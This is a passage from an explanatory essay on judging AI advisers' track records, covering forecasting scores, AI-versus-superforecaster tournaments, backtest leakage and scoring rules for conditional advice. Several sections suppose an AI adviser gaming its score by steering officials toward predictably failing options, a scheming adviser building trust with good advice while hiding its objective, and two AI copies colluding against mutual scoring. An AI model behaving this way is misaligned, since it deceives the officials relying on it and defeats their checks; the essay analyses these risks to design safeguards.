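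A Canadian study, *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), produced very different results. It covered 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts who worked on the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. The internal versions of their reports gave each forecast a numerical probability, such as a one in ten chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Two experts from outside the analysts' division worked out whether the predicted events had happened. As a check, both coded the same 50 forecasts, and they agreed on 90 per cent.

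The analysts were on the right side of 50 per cent for 94 per cent of the forecasts. Their probabilities accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20 per cent for the best of Tetlock's experts. They were also well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities were close to the actual frequencies. When they erred, they were usually too cautious, whereas Tetlock's experts were overconfident. Mandel and Barnes could correct much of this caution afterwards by making the forecasts more extreme, for instance by changing 75 per cent to 90 per cent. This cut the average gap between probability and frequency from about 13 percentage points to about 5.

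Mandel and Barnes think accountability explains much of the difference. The analysts had to defend their forecasts to managers and knew that a mistake on an important issue would have serious consequences. Tetlock's experts faced no such pressure. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), he had to promise them anonymity to get them to take part. Managers also reviewed the Canadian forecasts and other officials commented on the drafts, so the forecasts were the work of several people.

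The questions may matter just as much. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, praise the study but worry about "apple-orange comparisons". Tetlock asked all his experts the same kind of set question, while the Canadian analysts made forecasts as they wrote their reports and could presumably stay silent where they had no idea. The analysts also forecast no more than about a year ahead. Some of their forecasts may have been fairly easy, since most countries don't start a war in any given six months. Mandel and Barnes compare the analysts with Tetlock's experts, who answered different questions. They don't compare them with a simple rule, such as "nothing will change", applied to the analysts' own questions.

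The analysts also did well on the forecasts that coders marked as harder. Given one event that happened and one that did not, they had assigned the higher probability to the one that happened about 91 per cent of the time among the harder forecasts and 97 per cent among the easier ones. Mandel and Barnes had dropped about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the outcome was unclear, but overall accuracy was still good when they put these back with half-way scores. So the analysts probably had real skill, but nobody can say how much of the gap with Tetlock's experts comes from skill and how much from accountability or the questions.

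Mandel and Barnes's study provides little evidence about advice, because the analysts' job was to inform policy without recommending any. The study also left out conditional forecasts, which are about what would follow if something else happened first. These made up 15 per cent of the judgements in the reports, and a government needs them when it asks what effect a threat would have.

### Records of AI advisers

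An AI adviser's track record soon goes out of date. At ten major decisions a year, the ministry would need 15 years to collect 150, and the developer will have replaced the adviser many times by then. A human expert changes gradually, so old successes are still some evidence of current skill. A new version of an AI system may have learned from different data and under different rewards, and it starts with no record of its own. If the developer's methods have stayed much the same, the old version's record is some evidence about the new one, but the ministry has no simple way to find out how much. A correction like the Canadian one, fitted to one version's excessive caution, might make an overconfident successor worse.

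The ministry could give the new version the old questions and check whether it makes the same recommendations. Where it does, the old version's results are some evidence about the new one. But the new version's training data may include accounts of how those decisions turned out, which is a problem for any backtest (a test on past events).

Copies of one AI system can build up a record much faster than a person can. If 150 ministries consult the same version, they could gather 150 outcomes in a year. But the copies are likely to repeat one another's errors. If the version overrates wage subsidies, it will do so for every ministry that asks about them, and the outcomes will be correlated. The table shows how many independent decisions a record is equivalent to at different correlations.

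| Correlation between outcomes | 150 decisions | 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | about 60 | about 99 |
| 0.1 | about 9 | about 10 |

An AI system can also answer far more questions than any person, which is its main advantage. The ministry could ask for a recommendation on every decision, however small, and store the answers before anybody knows the result. The record would then include the failures that people forget and the advice that nobody followed. To get the full benefit, the ministry would have to choose questions on unrelated subjects, so that one mistaken belief or one recession doesn't affect them all. But the more varied the questions, the less some of them have to do with the decision at hand. Ten thousand answers about bus routes, school meals and hospital rotas would show very precisely how good the adviser is on those subjects, but that may not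 help a government judge its advice on whether to threaten a neighbouring country.

Because questioning an AI is cheap, the ministry can also test many advisers and may pick one that was merely lucky. Suppose it tries 50 combinations of AI model and instructions on 20 past decisions and keeps the best. If all 50 are guessing independently, there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one will get 15 or more right. To guard against this, the ministry can test the winner on decisions that weren't used to choose it, where a guesser should get about ten out of 20. This test would not catch a scheming adviser that had given good advice to win trust.

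## Forecasting scores: what they measure and how AI systems do

Forecasts are easier to score than decisions. If the adviser said in January that there was an 80 per cent chance of unemployment staying below 6 per cent all year, the ministry can look up the figures in December. With enough forecasts like this, it can give the adviser a score. But it has to choose the scoring rule carefully, because some rules reward exaggeration.

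### The Brier score

The best-known rule for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster stated, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always forecasts 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

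The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they state their real probabilities. To see why, suppose a forecaster thinks an event has probability q but states p. The forecaster expects to lose (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, which comes to

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term, q(1 − q), doesn't depend on the probability the forecaster states. The other term is a square, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals q. The forecaster therefore gets the lowest expected loss by stating the probability they actually believe.

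Other rules that look fair can fail this test. Suppose the ministry averaged the absolute differences between p and o instead of the squared differences. A forecaster who thinks an event is 70 per cent likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so, but only 0.30 for claiming to be certain it will happen. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is 0.21 for the honest answer and 0.30 for the claim of certainty.

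The proof applies only to forecasters who want a low average score. Someone who wants to finish first among 500 entrants may do better by exaggerating, since a lucky run of extreme forecasts can beat a score that is merely good.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose 70 out of 100 events happen. A forecaster who says 70 per cent for every one of them scores 0.21. Another forecaster says 90 per cent for half the events and 50 per cent for the rest, and these figures turn out to be right, with 45 of the first 50 events happening and 25 of the others. The score is then

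(0.5 × 0.09) + (0.5 × 0.25) = 0.17.

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, because events happen as often as they say. The one who scores 0.17 is also better at discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. Statisticians can split any Brier score into parts that show the difference:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

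Uncertainty depends only on the events and is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 here. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies, and is zero for both forecasters. Discrimination measures how far the actual frequency in each of the forecaster's groups is from the overall frequency. The groups at 90 and 50 per cent are each 20 points from the overall 70 per cent, so discrimination is 0.2² = 0.04, which lowers the score to 0.17.

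A government in a crisis needs discrimination most. If one crisis in 20 leads to war, an adviser that always forecasts a 5 per cent chance of war is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a dangerous crisis from a harmless one. Its Brier score would still be about 0.05, which looks far better than 0.17, because it is easy to score well on rare events. Brier scores are therefore comparable only when the forecasters answered the same questions or someone has corrected for how hard the questions were.

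Good calibration overall can also hide bad calibration on one subject. Suppose that when the adviser says 80 per cent, the event happens 95 per cent of the time in trade policy and 65 per cent of the time in employment policy. With equal numbers of each, the adviser looks perfectly calibrated overall, and the labour ministry would trust forecasts that are much too confident. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) warns that pooling subjects can hide large differences like these in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

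Events that could happen at any time make calibration harder to measure. Suppose an adviser gives a 20 per cent chance to each of 100 possible wars starting within ten years, and four have started after two years. The other 96 questions are still open, so if the government scores only the questions with answers, it will find that wars given a 20 per cent chance happened every time. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) demonstrates the effect with data from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Only 35 events, or 1.7 per cent of the sample, came from questions with deadlines still in the future, but including them visibly changed the calibration results. The government can avoid this bias by leaving out every question whose deadline has not passed, even if the event has already happened.

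### AI systems against the best human forecasters

By late 2026 the best AI forecasting systems were roughly as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasting, and from tournaments on Metaculus.

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates the rest from databases on subjects such as armed conflict and share prices. As Epoch AI points out, the outcomes are still unknown when the AI systems answer, so no system can have learned them in training. The human benchmark is a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

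The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, published its latest results in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, draws up sub-questions, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several AI models. A test comparing its accuracy with the superforecasters' gave a p-value of 0.41, so the gap between them could easily be due to chance. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't prove that the systems and the superforecasters are equally good, because a modest difference in either direction would also fit the data.

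The comparison is also indirect. The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, before most of the AI systems existed, and the Institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare answers to different questions. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that AI systems keep improving while the human score stays fixed. The company has a commercial interest, but the Institute also says that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

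Another problem is that ForecastBench shows entrants a market price for each market question, taken ten days before their forecasts are due, and that price already contains a human forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with the market price on the due date, which was slightly more accurate than the price entrants had seen. It found that 442 entries did significantly worse than the due-date price and, after a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each beat the price when Dominus tested it on its own. Dominus is a pseudonym, but the code is published.

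Providing the market price greatly improves the scores of the simple AI models that ForecastBench runs as a baseline. On the benchmark's scale from 0 to 100, always forecasting 50 per cent scores 50. The baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. The leading systems have research tools that these models lack, so they may need the price much less. Still, a government that asks what a rival will do next month may have no market price to give its adviser, and good results on questions that come with one could make the adviser look better than it is.

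### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus tests humans and AI systems on the same questions at the same time. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports on its spring tournament, in which 173 bots (automated AI forecasters) answered 297 questions that resolved between January and May. Metaculus had ten professional forecasters answer 99 of those questions and hid their forecasts from the bots. To guard against luck, it picked the ten best bots by their results on the other questions. It then combined each group's forecasts into a team forecast.

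The teams are scored by comparing the logarithms of the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome, which is also a proper rule. On a yes-or-no question, a gap of 20 points is the difference between giving the actual outcome 61 per cent and giving it 50 per cent. The table shows the bot team's score against the professionals in each season. Negative numbers mean that the professionals were ahead.

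| Season | Bot team's average score per question | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for spring ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots might have been somewhat worse than the professionals or slightly better. To reduce the margin of error to one point either way, Metaculus would need about 1,300 shared questions instead of 99. The summer result, published in December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), has a p-value of 0.935 and gives no real sign of a difference between the two groups.

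Nine of the ten professionals still ranked individually above every bot in the spring, and four did so in the summer. The best bot on its own did worse in the spring than the team of ten bots, at −4.5 points, so a ministry that consults a single system shouldn't assume it will perform as well as the team.

The Metaculus Cup is a more open contest, with hundreds of entrants. AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the edition that ended on 5 September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times. It was the first time an AI had won. Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that Metaculus users had put the chance of a bot winning at 15 per cent earlier that summer.

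The Cup is weaker evidence than the tournament with professionals. It has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot, and the people who enter aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. The newsletter Telling the Future (2026) calls such results closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests, even though its author works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters. He also notes that top human forecasters use AI for research, so a human score may include AI help.

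All these scores are for complete systems, which include instructions and news sources as well as an AI model. In the spring tournament, the best simple bot run by Metaculus itself, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, finished outside the top ten. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems. So a ministry that types its question into an ordinary chatbot is not using the system that did well in the tournament, even if both use the same model.

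### Ranking new ventures

Most tournament questions are not much like choosing between research programmes or business plans. Felipe Csaszar and two colleagues came closer in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), where they asked AI models which of 30 new technology ventures would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The models made their predictions while the campaigns were still running, so nobody knew the results. Each model compared the ventures in pairs, and the researchers turned its answers into a ranking.

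The best model's ranking correlated at 0.74 with the actual order. The rankings by human evaluators, who included experienced managers and three investors with business degrees, correlated at between 0.04 and 0.45. The model's result is impressive for a task that involved judging unfamiliar products.

But 30 ventures is a small sample. By a standard approximation, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.5 to 0.87 for the best model and about 0.1 to 0.7 for the best human result, so the two overlap. The best model's score may also be partly due to luck, because it was the highest of several. Money raised in a few weeks is only an early indicator of whether a business will last. A foundation could run a similar test on grant applications, for example by asking its adviser which projects will publish results within a year, but this would not show which results will matter most.

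### Backtests and leaked answers

A live tournament takes months to settle a few hundred questions, but a backtest can score thousands overnight. Developers give the AI adviser old questions and the news from before each event, then compare its forecasts with what happened. They can then change its instructions and run the same questions again. A person can't repeat the test like this because they would remember how the events turned out.

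A backtest works only if the adviser has no access to the answers, and later information can leak in several ways. The model's training data may cover the event, and telling the model to ignore it doesn't reliably fix the problem. A search tool may return a page updated after the event, or an article with the wrong date. The choice of questions can also hint at the answers, because someone writing questions about 2024 today may pick disputes that later became wars and forget the ones that died down.

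A small leak of answers can reverse a comparison between forecasters. Suppose an adviser's true Brier score is 0.20 and human experts score 0.19 on the same questions. If the adviser finds the answer to one question in ten and scores close to zero on those, its average falls to about 0.18, and it appears to beat the experts.

In spring 2026, Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) stated that every outside claim of AI matching the best human forecasters rested on backtests, and that nobody had reproduced those results in live tests. The later live results make it much more believable that AI can match these forecasters, but they don't show that any particular backtest was free of leaks.

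The ministry can guard against leaked answers by using only events that happened after the model's training data ends, and by supplying news from an archive that nobody has changed since. It should also compare the adviser's backtest score with its score on live questions of the same kind, because a sharp drop on the live ones would suggest a leak. But these precautions limit a backtest of a recent model to recent events, so it can't show how well the model forecasts ten years ahead.

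### Years and decades

The best-known evidence on very long forecasts comes from human forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues (2023), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored predictions experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. The questions covered things that seldom change, such as which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders run. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. Accuracy also fell faster over longer time spans on the subjects where specialists had no advantage.

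So some long-range forecasting is possible, at least on slow-moving subjects. But a forecaster can do fairly well on those subjects by predicting little change, and the forecasts covered only a few periods of history. The results are little help in judging whether peace will last on one particular border, because a war can start within days.

There is no comparable record for AI systems. Alexander describes an ideal experiment in which researchers would remove everything an AI knows about recent decades and then ask it to forecast them. Researchers could do this by training a model only on old texts, but it would have much less to learn from than current systems, so its failures might be weak evidence about theirs. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks people are still better than AI at forecasting years ahead. Nobody has tested this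 rigorously, because capable AI forecasters are too new.

Short-range scores can't always settle disagreements about the long run either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* followed up on forecasts that 169 people made in 2022. On 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate. The two groups had disagreed sharply about the risk of human extinction by 2100, and their similar scores over three years don't show which group is closer to the truth.

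Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. This matters to the foundation because the value of a safety programme depends on what AI systems will soon be able to do. In summer 2026, for example, these forecasters saw only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, that year. They usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, which may work badly in a field that changes so fast. Alexander also reports the view that these misses have a single cause, which would make them one large error rather than many separate ones. Either way, an adviser's high score on elections and prices is little reason to trust its forecasts about AI.

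### Which parts of the advice a score covers

Tournament organisers choose questions they can settle. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* (2026) asks for questions with an objective answer by the end of 2027 and a source that settles it. It prefers a question about whether a named NASA dataset will rank 2027 as the warmest year on record to one about whether 2027 will be "especially hot". Good Judgment says in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons. These choices make sense for a test, but they leave out much of what a government or a foundation wants to know.

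The labour ministry's decision is the closest to what the tests measure, because whether unemployment will stay below 6 per cent next year and whether 40,000 people will enrol are ordinary tournament questions. If the adviser has a good live score on several hundred similar questions, the ministry has good reason to use the adviser's figures for the budget. The score is much weaker evidence of how well the adviser can predict what trainees will earn in five years, and it doesn't show whether the adviser has left a better design off the list.

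The foundation can treat a good forecasting score as evidence that an adviser can predict, for example, whether a research group will release a working tool by next December, but not that it can judge whether the tool will matter. An adviser could predict every publication date correctly and still recommend a programme that rests on a mistaken idea. A good forecaster in 1880 could have predicted how many papers physicists would publish about the aether without realising that the aether didn't exist. The foundation could turn part of its question into a forecast, perhaps by asking whether a panel of experts in 2031 will rate the programme a success. But that would test whether the adviser can predict the panel's rating, which may be wrong.

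The government's question about the troops on its ally's border sounds like a tournament question, and AI systems now do well on those. If the adviser says there is a 70 per cent chance that the troops will leave within three months, its past score on similar questions is a good guide to how much to trust that figure. But as Telling the Future argues, decision-makers need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it more or less likely. The 70 per cent already includes the adviser's guess about what the government will do. The chance could be 80 per cent if the government makes the threat and 60 per cent if it doesn't, or the other way round.

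## Conditional forecasts: scoring claims about what each option would do

The government needs one forecast of whether the troops will leave if it makes the threat, and another of whether they will leave if it doesn't. These are conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an event if something else happens. Any advice that compares options depends on forecasts like these, even if the adviser never writes them down. They are much harder to score than ordinary forecasts, because the government will take only one option.

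### Conditional and causal forecasts

"How likely is war if a government mobilises its army?" can be answered with a conditional or a causal forecast. A conditional forecast, P(war | mobilise), estimates how often war follows when governments mobilise. A causal forecast, P(war | do(mobilise)), estimates how likely war would be if a government mobilised deliberately, regardless of what would otherwise have led it to do so.

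The answers differ because governments tend to mobilise when they are already in danger. Suppose that in 50 of 100 crises the rival is preparing to attack, and in the other 50 it is bluffing. Mobilising raises the chance of war by 10 percentage points in either case, but governments can often tell which they face and mobilise mostly when the rival is preparing to attack.

| Type of crisis | Number | Chance of war | Wars |
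|---|---|---|---|
| Real danger, government mobilises | 40 | 60% | 24 |
| Real danger, government doesn't mobilise | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Bluff, government mobilises | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Bluff, government doesn't mobilise | 40 | 10% | 4 |

War follows 26 of the 50 mobilisations, or 52 per cent, but only 9 of the other 50 crises, or 18 per cent. Those are the correct conditional forecasts for someone who can't tell the two kinds of crisis apart. But if every government mobilised, 40 per cent of the crises would end in war, and if none did, 30 per cent would. Mobilising therefore raises the risk of war by 10 points, and a government that took the 34-point gap between the forecasts as the effect of mobilising would overestimate it more than threefold.

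Scoring the forecasts wouldn't expose this mistake, because an adviser that forecasts 52 per cent when governments mobilise and 18 per cent when they don't is perfectly calibrated.

The gap closes if the adviser knows which kind of crisis it faces. In the dangerous crises, the two forecasts are 60 and 50 per cent, and the difference between them is the true effect. The government should therefore tell the adviser everything that will influence its decision and ask for a separate forecast for each combination of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team but manageable for an AI system. At least one forecasting company already tries something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method can't correct for a circumstance that nobody thought to include.

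### How well AI systems do

AI systems that forecast well may still do badly on conditional questions. In about 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand how conditional questions work. The institute's experts expect gradual improvement. In 2026 they still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, although the best systems had by then caught up on the institute's main test.

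Causal forecasts are harder to test because history happens only once, but a computer game can be replayed. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) used Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete for territory, technology and wealth. AI models read a report on a game at turn 60 and forecast what would happen later. To test causal forecasts, the researchers copied the saved game, changed one thing, such as making a civilisation a republic or giving it 500 gold, and let the game continue.

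All nine models forecast the altered games better when told about the change, with average Brier scores improving by 0.013 to 0.062. These gains are modest, given that the same models averaged between 0.220 and 0.313 on the ordinary yes-or-no questions, where always answering 50 per cent would score 0.25.

A further check is hard to interpret. When Lee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 a condition that changed nothing, its Brier score stayed about the same, at 0.165 compared with 0.169. With the real change to a republic, the score rose to 0.360. They conclude that the model was responding to the change itself and not just to the word "if". But 0.360 is a much worse score, so responding to the change seems to have made the model's forecasts less accurate in this run, which doesn't fit easily with the gains elsewhere.

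Lee and colleagues call these tests demonstrations. Models that forecast Freeciv well also tended to do better on real-world questions, with a correlation of 0.43. But the game's computer opponents follow fixed rules, while a rival state can work out what the government is trying to achieve and change its own plans.

*CivWorldBench* (2026) also tests models in simulated worlds with several competing players. It calls current models "competent trend extrapolators but weak causal simulators", and it found that forecasting skill alone did not explain how useful a model's advice was. This is direct evidence, though from a game, that a ministry can't choose an adviser by forecasting score alone.

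*WhatIf-Bench* (2026) is more encouraging. It uses simulators of real systems to test how well models predict a quantity's response to an event. The leading language models had the best overall scores. All the methods did worse when the event went beyond anything in the history they had seen, but the language models still clearly beat the simple methods. This matters for policy advice, which often concerns options beyond past experience, such as a larger subsidy than anyone has tried.

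A test on real policies has to estimate what would have happened without them. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) does this for five policy changes affecting Weibo Annotations, a fact-checking feature on the Chinese social network Weibo. The researchers fitted a statistical model to activity before each change and projected it forward. They labelled the effect an increase or a decrease if actual activity was more than 20 per cent above or below the projection, and stable otherwise. AI models and 12 people familiar with the feature answered the same 40 questions. This is a practical way to test causal forecasts about real decisions, but the correct answers depend on the accuracy of the projections. And because all 40 questions concern the same five changes, a forecaster could score well by understanding a few of them.

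### How a score can reward bad advice

Say the labour ministry is choosing between two designs for its subsidy. Design A has a 60 per cent chance of meeting the ministry's target and design B has a 10 per cent chance, and the adviser knows this. The ministry will adopt whichever design the adviser rates higher, then use the result to give the adviser's forecast for that design a Brier score. It can't score the forecast for the other design because it will never see how that design would have performed.

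If the adviser is honest, the ministry adopts A. The forecast of 60 per cent scores 0.16 if A succeeds and 0.36 if it fails, so the expected loss is

(0.6 × 0.16) + (0.4 × 0.36) = 0.24.

But the adviser could claim that A has no chance of success and still give B its true 10 per cent. The ministry would then adopt B, and the expected loss would be

(0.1 × 0.81) + (0.9 × 0.01) = 0.09.

The adviser therefore scores better by steering the ministry to a design that will almost certainly fail. Its false claim about A doesn't lower its score because nobody tries A.

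For a fixed question, the Brier score is still a proper scoring rule, but even a forecaster who reports the true probability, q, has an expected loss of q(1 − q). That loss is largest when q is 50 per cent and falls to zero as q approaches 0 or 100 per cent. A forecaster can't usually change q, but an adviser's answer determines which option is scored, and so which q applies. The adviser can therefore expect a better score by recommending options with predictable results, including predictable failures.

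An AI adviser wouldn't have to plan any of this. If developers trained it on how well its forecasts scored for the options people chose, training could reinforce undue pessimism about uncertain options. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* describes the same conflict of interest, in which an adviser that aims for accuracy has an incentive to steer people towards more predictable actions. This would be especially bad for the foundation, because the most valuable research is often hard to predict.

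One partial remedy is to score the adviser on decisions it can't influence, such as those of other ministries that never see its forecasts. This removes the reward for steering decisions, but conditional forecasts can still be confused with causal ones, because the other ministries also had reasons for their choices.

Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that if the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule can give the adviser a reason to be truthful about every option. The adviser gains nothing from being accurate about options that nobody will try. They also showed that it is still possible to reward an adviser for honestly naming the best option.

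### Choosing partly by lot

In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) showed how to reward an adviser for honesty about every option. The decision maker must give each option some chance of being chosen, then divide the adviser's score by the chance the chosen option had. The researchers compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If every question might be marked, and the less likely ones count for more, students have no reason to neglect any.

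In the ministry's case, it could adopt the higher-rated design with a 90 per cent chance and the other with a 10 per cent chance. If the adviser is honest, its expected loss is

0.9 × (0.24 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.09 / 0.1) = 0.33.

If it claims that A can't succeed, the ministry will probably adopt B, but there is a 10 per cent chance that it will adopt A. The adviser's forecast of zero for A has an expected loss of 0.60, because A succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The total is now

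0.9 × (0.09 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.60 / 0.1) = 0.69.

The adviser can now expect a better score from honesty than from lying, but the ministry must sometimes adopt the design it thinks is worse. The ministry can make this less likely, but the scores then become much noisier because a few rare draws count heavily. The table shows this for an honest adviser facing repeated choices like this one. The last column shows roughly how many decisions the ministry needs before the margin of error on the adviser's average score is as small as the 0.36 gap between honesty and lying.

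| Chance of taking the lower-rated option | Largest possible penalty for one forecast | Standard deviation of the score | Decisions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.4 | 5 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.8 | 19 |
| 1% | 100 | 2.6 | 200 |

If the ministry had a 1 per cent chance of taking the lower-rated option in each decision, it would take that option about twice in 200 decisions, and those two results would dominate the adviser's score.

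The ministry may be able to accept these terms. If it already assigns towns to the two designs at random, it can score the forecasts for both. Random assignment also removes the difference between conditional and causal forecasts, because a town's circumstances do not affect which design it gets.

The government can't decide by lottery whether to threaten its rival. The draw would sometimes require it to make the threat, or leave its ally unprotected, against its own judgement, and a single unlucky draw could lead to war. The government also faces too few crises for the scores to average out. In principle, the method only requires the adviser to believe that the government will follow the draw. But a government that draws an option it thinks disastrous has a strong reason to ignore the result, and an adviser that expects this has no incentive to be honest about that option.

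### Rewarding the adviser for the result

Another approach is to ask the adviser only for the best option and how well it is likely to do, instead of seeking honest forecasts for every option. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) shows that this works if the adviser receives something like shares in the outcome. An adviser that gains when the project succeeds has an incentive to recommend the option most likely to succeed.

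The shares can also make the adviser honest about its expectations. The decision maker offers shares at many different prices, and the adviser buys every share that costs less than it expects the share to pay. How many it buys shows how well it expects the project to do. For a project that either succeeds or fails, a simple version of the score is

r × y − r²/2,

where r is the adviser's stated probability of success, y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and higher scores are better. An adviser that honestly recommends design A at 60 per cent expects (0.6 × 0.6) − 0.18 = 0.18. If it recommends B at 10 per cent, it expects only 0.005. If it recommends B and claims a 60 per cent chance of success, it expects to lose 0.12. In this case the rule amounts to the Brier score with a one-point bonus for success, all divided by two. The bonus removes the attraction of predictable failure.

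This method needs no lottery, so the government could use it for a decision about war. But Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that the method can't give the adviser a strict incentive to reveal anything about the results of its recommended option except their expected value. Suppose a threat could lead to a withdrawal, a long stand-off or a war. The government would learn how good the adviser expects the result to be overall, but not how likely war is. If the government also rewarded an accurate probability of war, the adviser would again have a reason to prefer options with predictable results.

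The decision maker also has to measure the outcome by what it really values. If the foundation rewarded the adviser for the number of papers published, it would get advice on how to produce papers.

These results also assume that the adviser cares which option people choose only because the choice affects its score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) relaxes this assumption. It considers experts who prefer some decisions to others, and the decision maker compensates them for decisions they dislike. This requires knowing what the experts want. A scheming AI hides its objective, and the ministry may have no reward to offer that the AI values as much as the decision itself.

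Hudson's own solution is to use several advisers and score them against one another, so that one adviser's gain is another's loss. Suppose two advisers know the true chances for designs A and B, and each one's score is the other's Brier loss minus its own. If both are honest, each expects a score of zero whichever design the ministry adopts, so neither gains by steering the ministry's choice. Now suppose one of them lies, and the ministry believes the more optimistic adviser about each design. If the liar claims that A can't succeed, the ministry will still adopt A, and the liar will expect to lose 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36. If the liar instead claims that B is certain to succeed, the ministry will adopt B and the liar will expect to lose even more.

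Hudson proves that competition of this kind lets the decision maker take its preferred option without a lottery. But the proof is about incentives, and two advisers who share a mistaken belief about A would never correct each other. Advisers could also cooperate, which might be easy for two copies of the same AI system.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

So far the adviser has affected the outcome only by influencing which option people choose. An ordinary forecast can also change the outcome if people act on it. Economists and computer scientists call this performative prediction.

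Suppose the government will mobilise if its adviser says that war is more likely than not. The rival would see mobilisation as preparation for an attack, and the chance of war would rise to 95 per cent. Without mobilisation, the chance is 20 per cent. Forecasts of 95 per cent and 20 per cent would both be perfectly calibrated, but the expected Brier loss is about 0.05 for the first and 0.16 for the second. An adviser that tries to minimise its expected loss will therefore predict war and help to cause it.

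Conversely, a useful warning can score badly because people act on it. If the adviser says there is an 80 per cent chance of an attack, the government might send reinforcements and cut the chance to 10 per cent. The adviser's expected Brier loss would then be 0.58, much worse than the 0.25 it would get for always saying 50 per cent, even though its warning may have prevented a war.

The government could ask for the chance of war if it mobilises and the chance if it doesn't. If the adviser answered 95 and 20 per cent, the government could see that mobilising was the danger. But this brings back the problem of scoring the forecast for the option not taken. The government could also keep some forecasts sealed until the events are over, so that nobody acts on them. Their scores would be a fair test of the adviser's forecasting, but the government would have to decide without those forecasts.

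### Deciding by market

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that organisations should use betting markets to choose between options. The organisation first decides how it will measure success. It then opens a market for each option, in which people trade contracts that pay out according to how successful that option is. It takes the option whose contracts have the highest price, cancels all trades in the other markets and returns the money.

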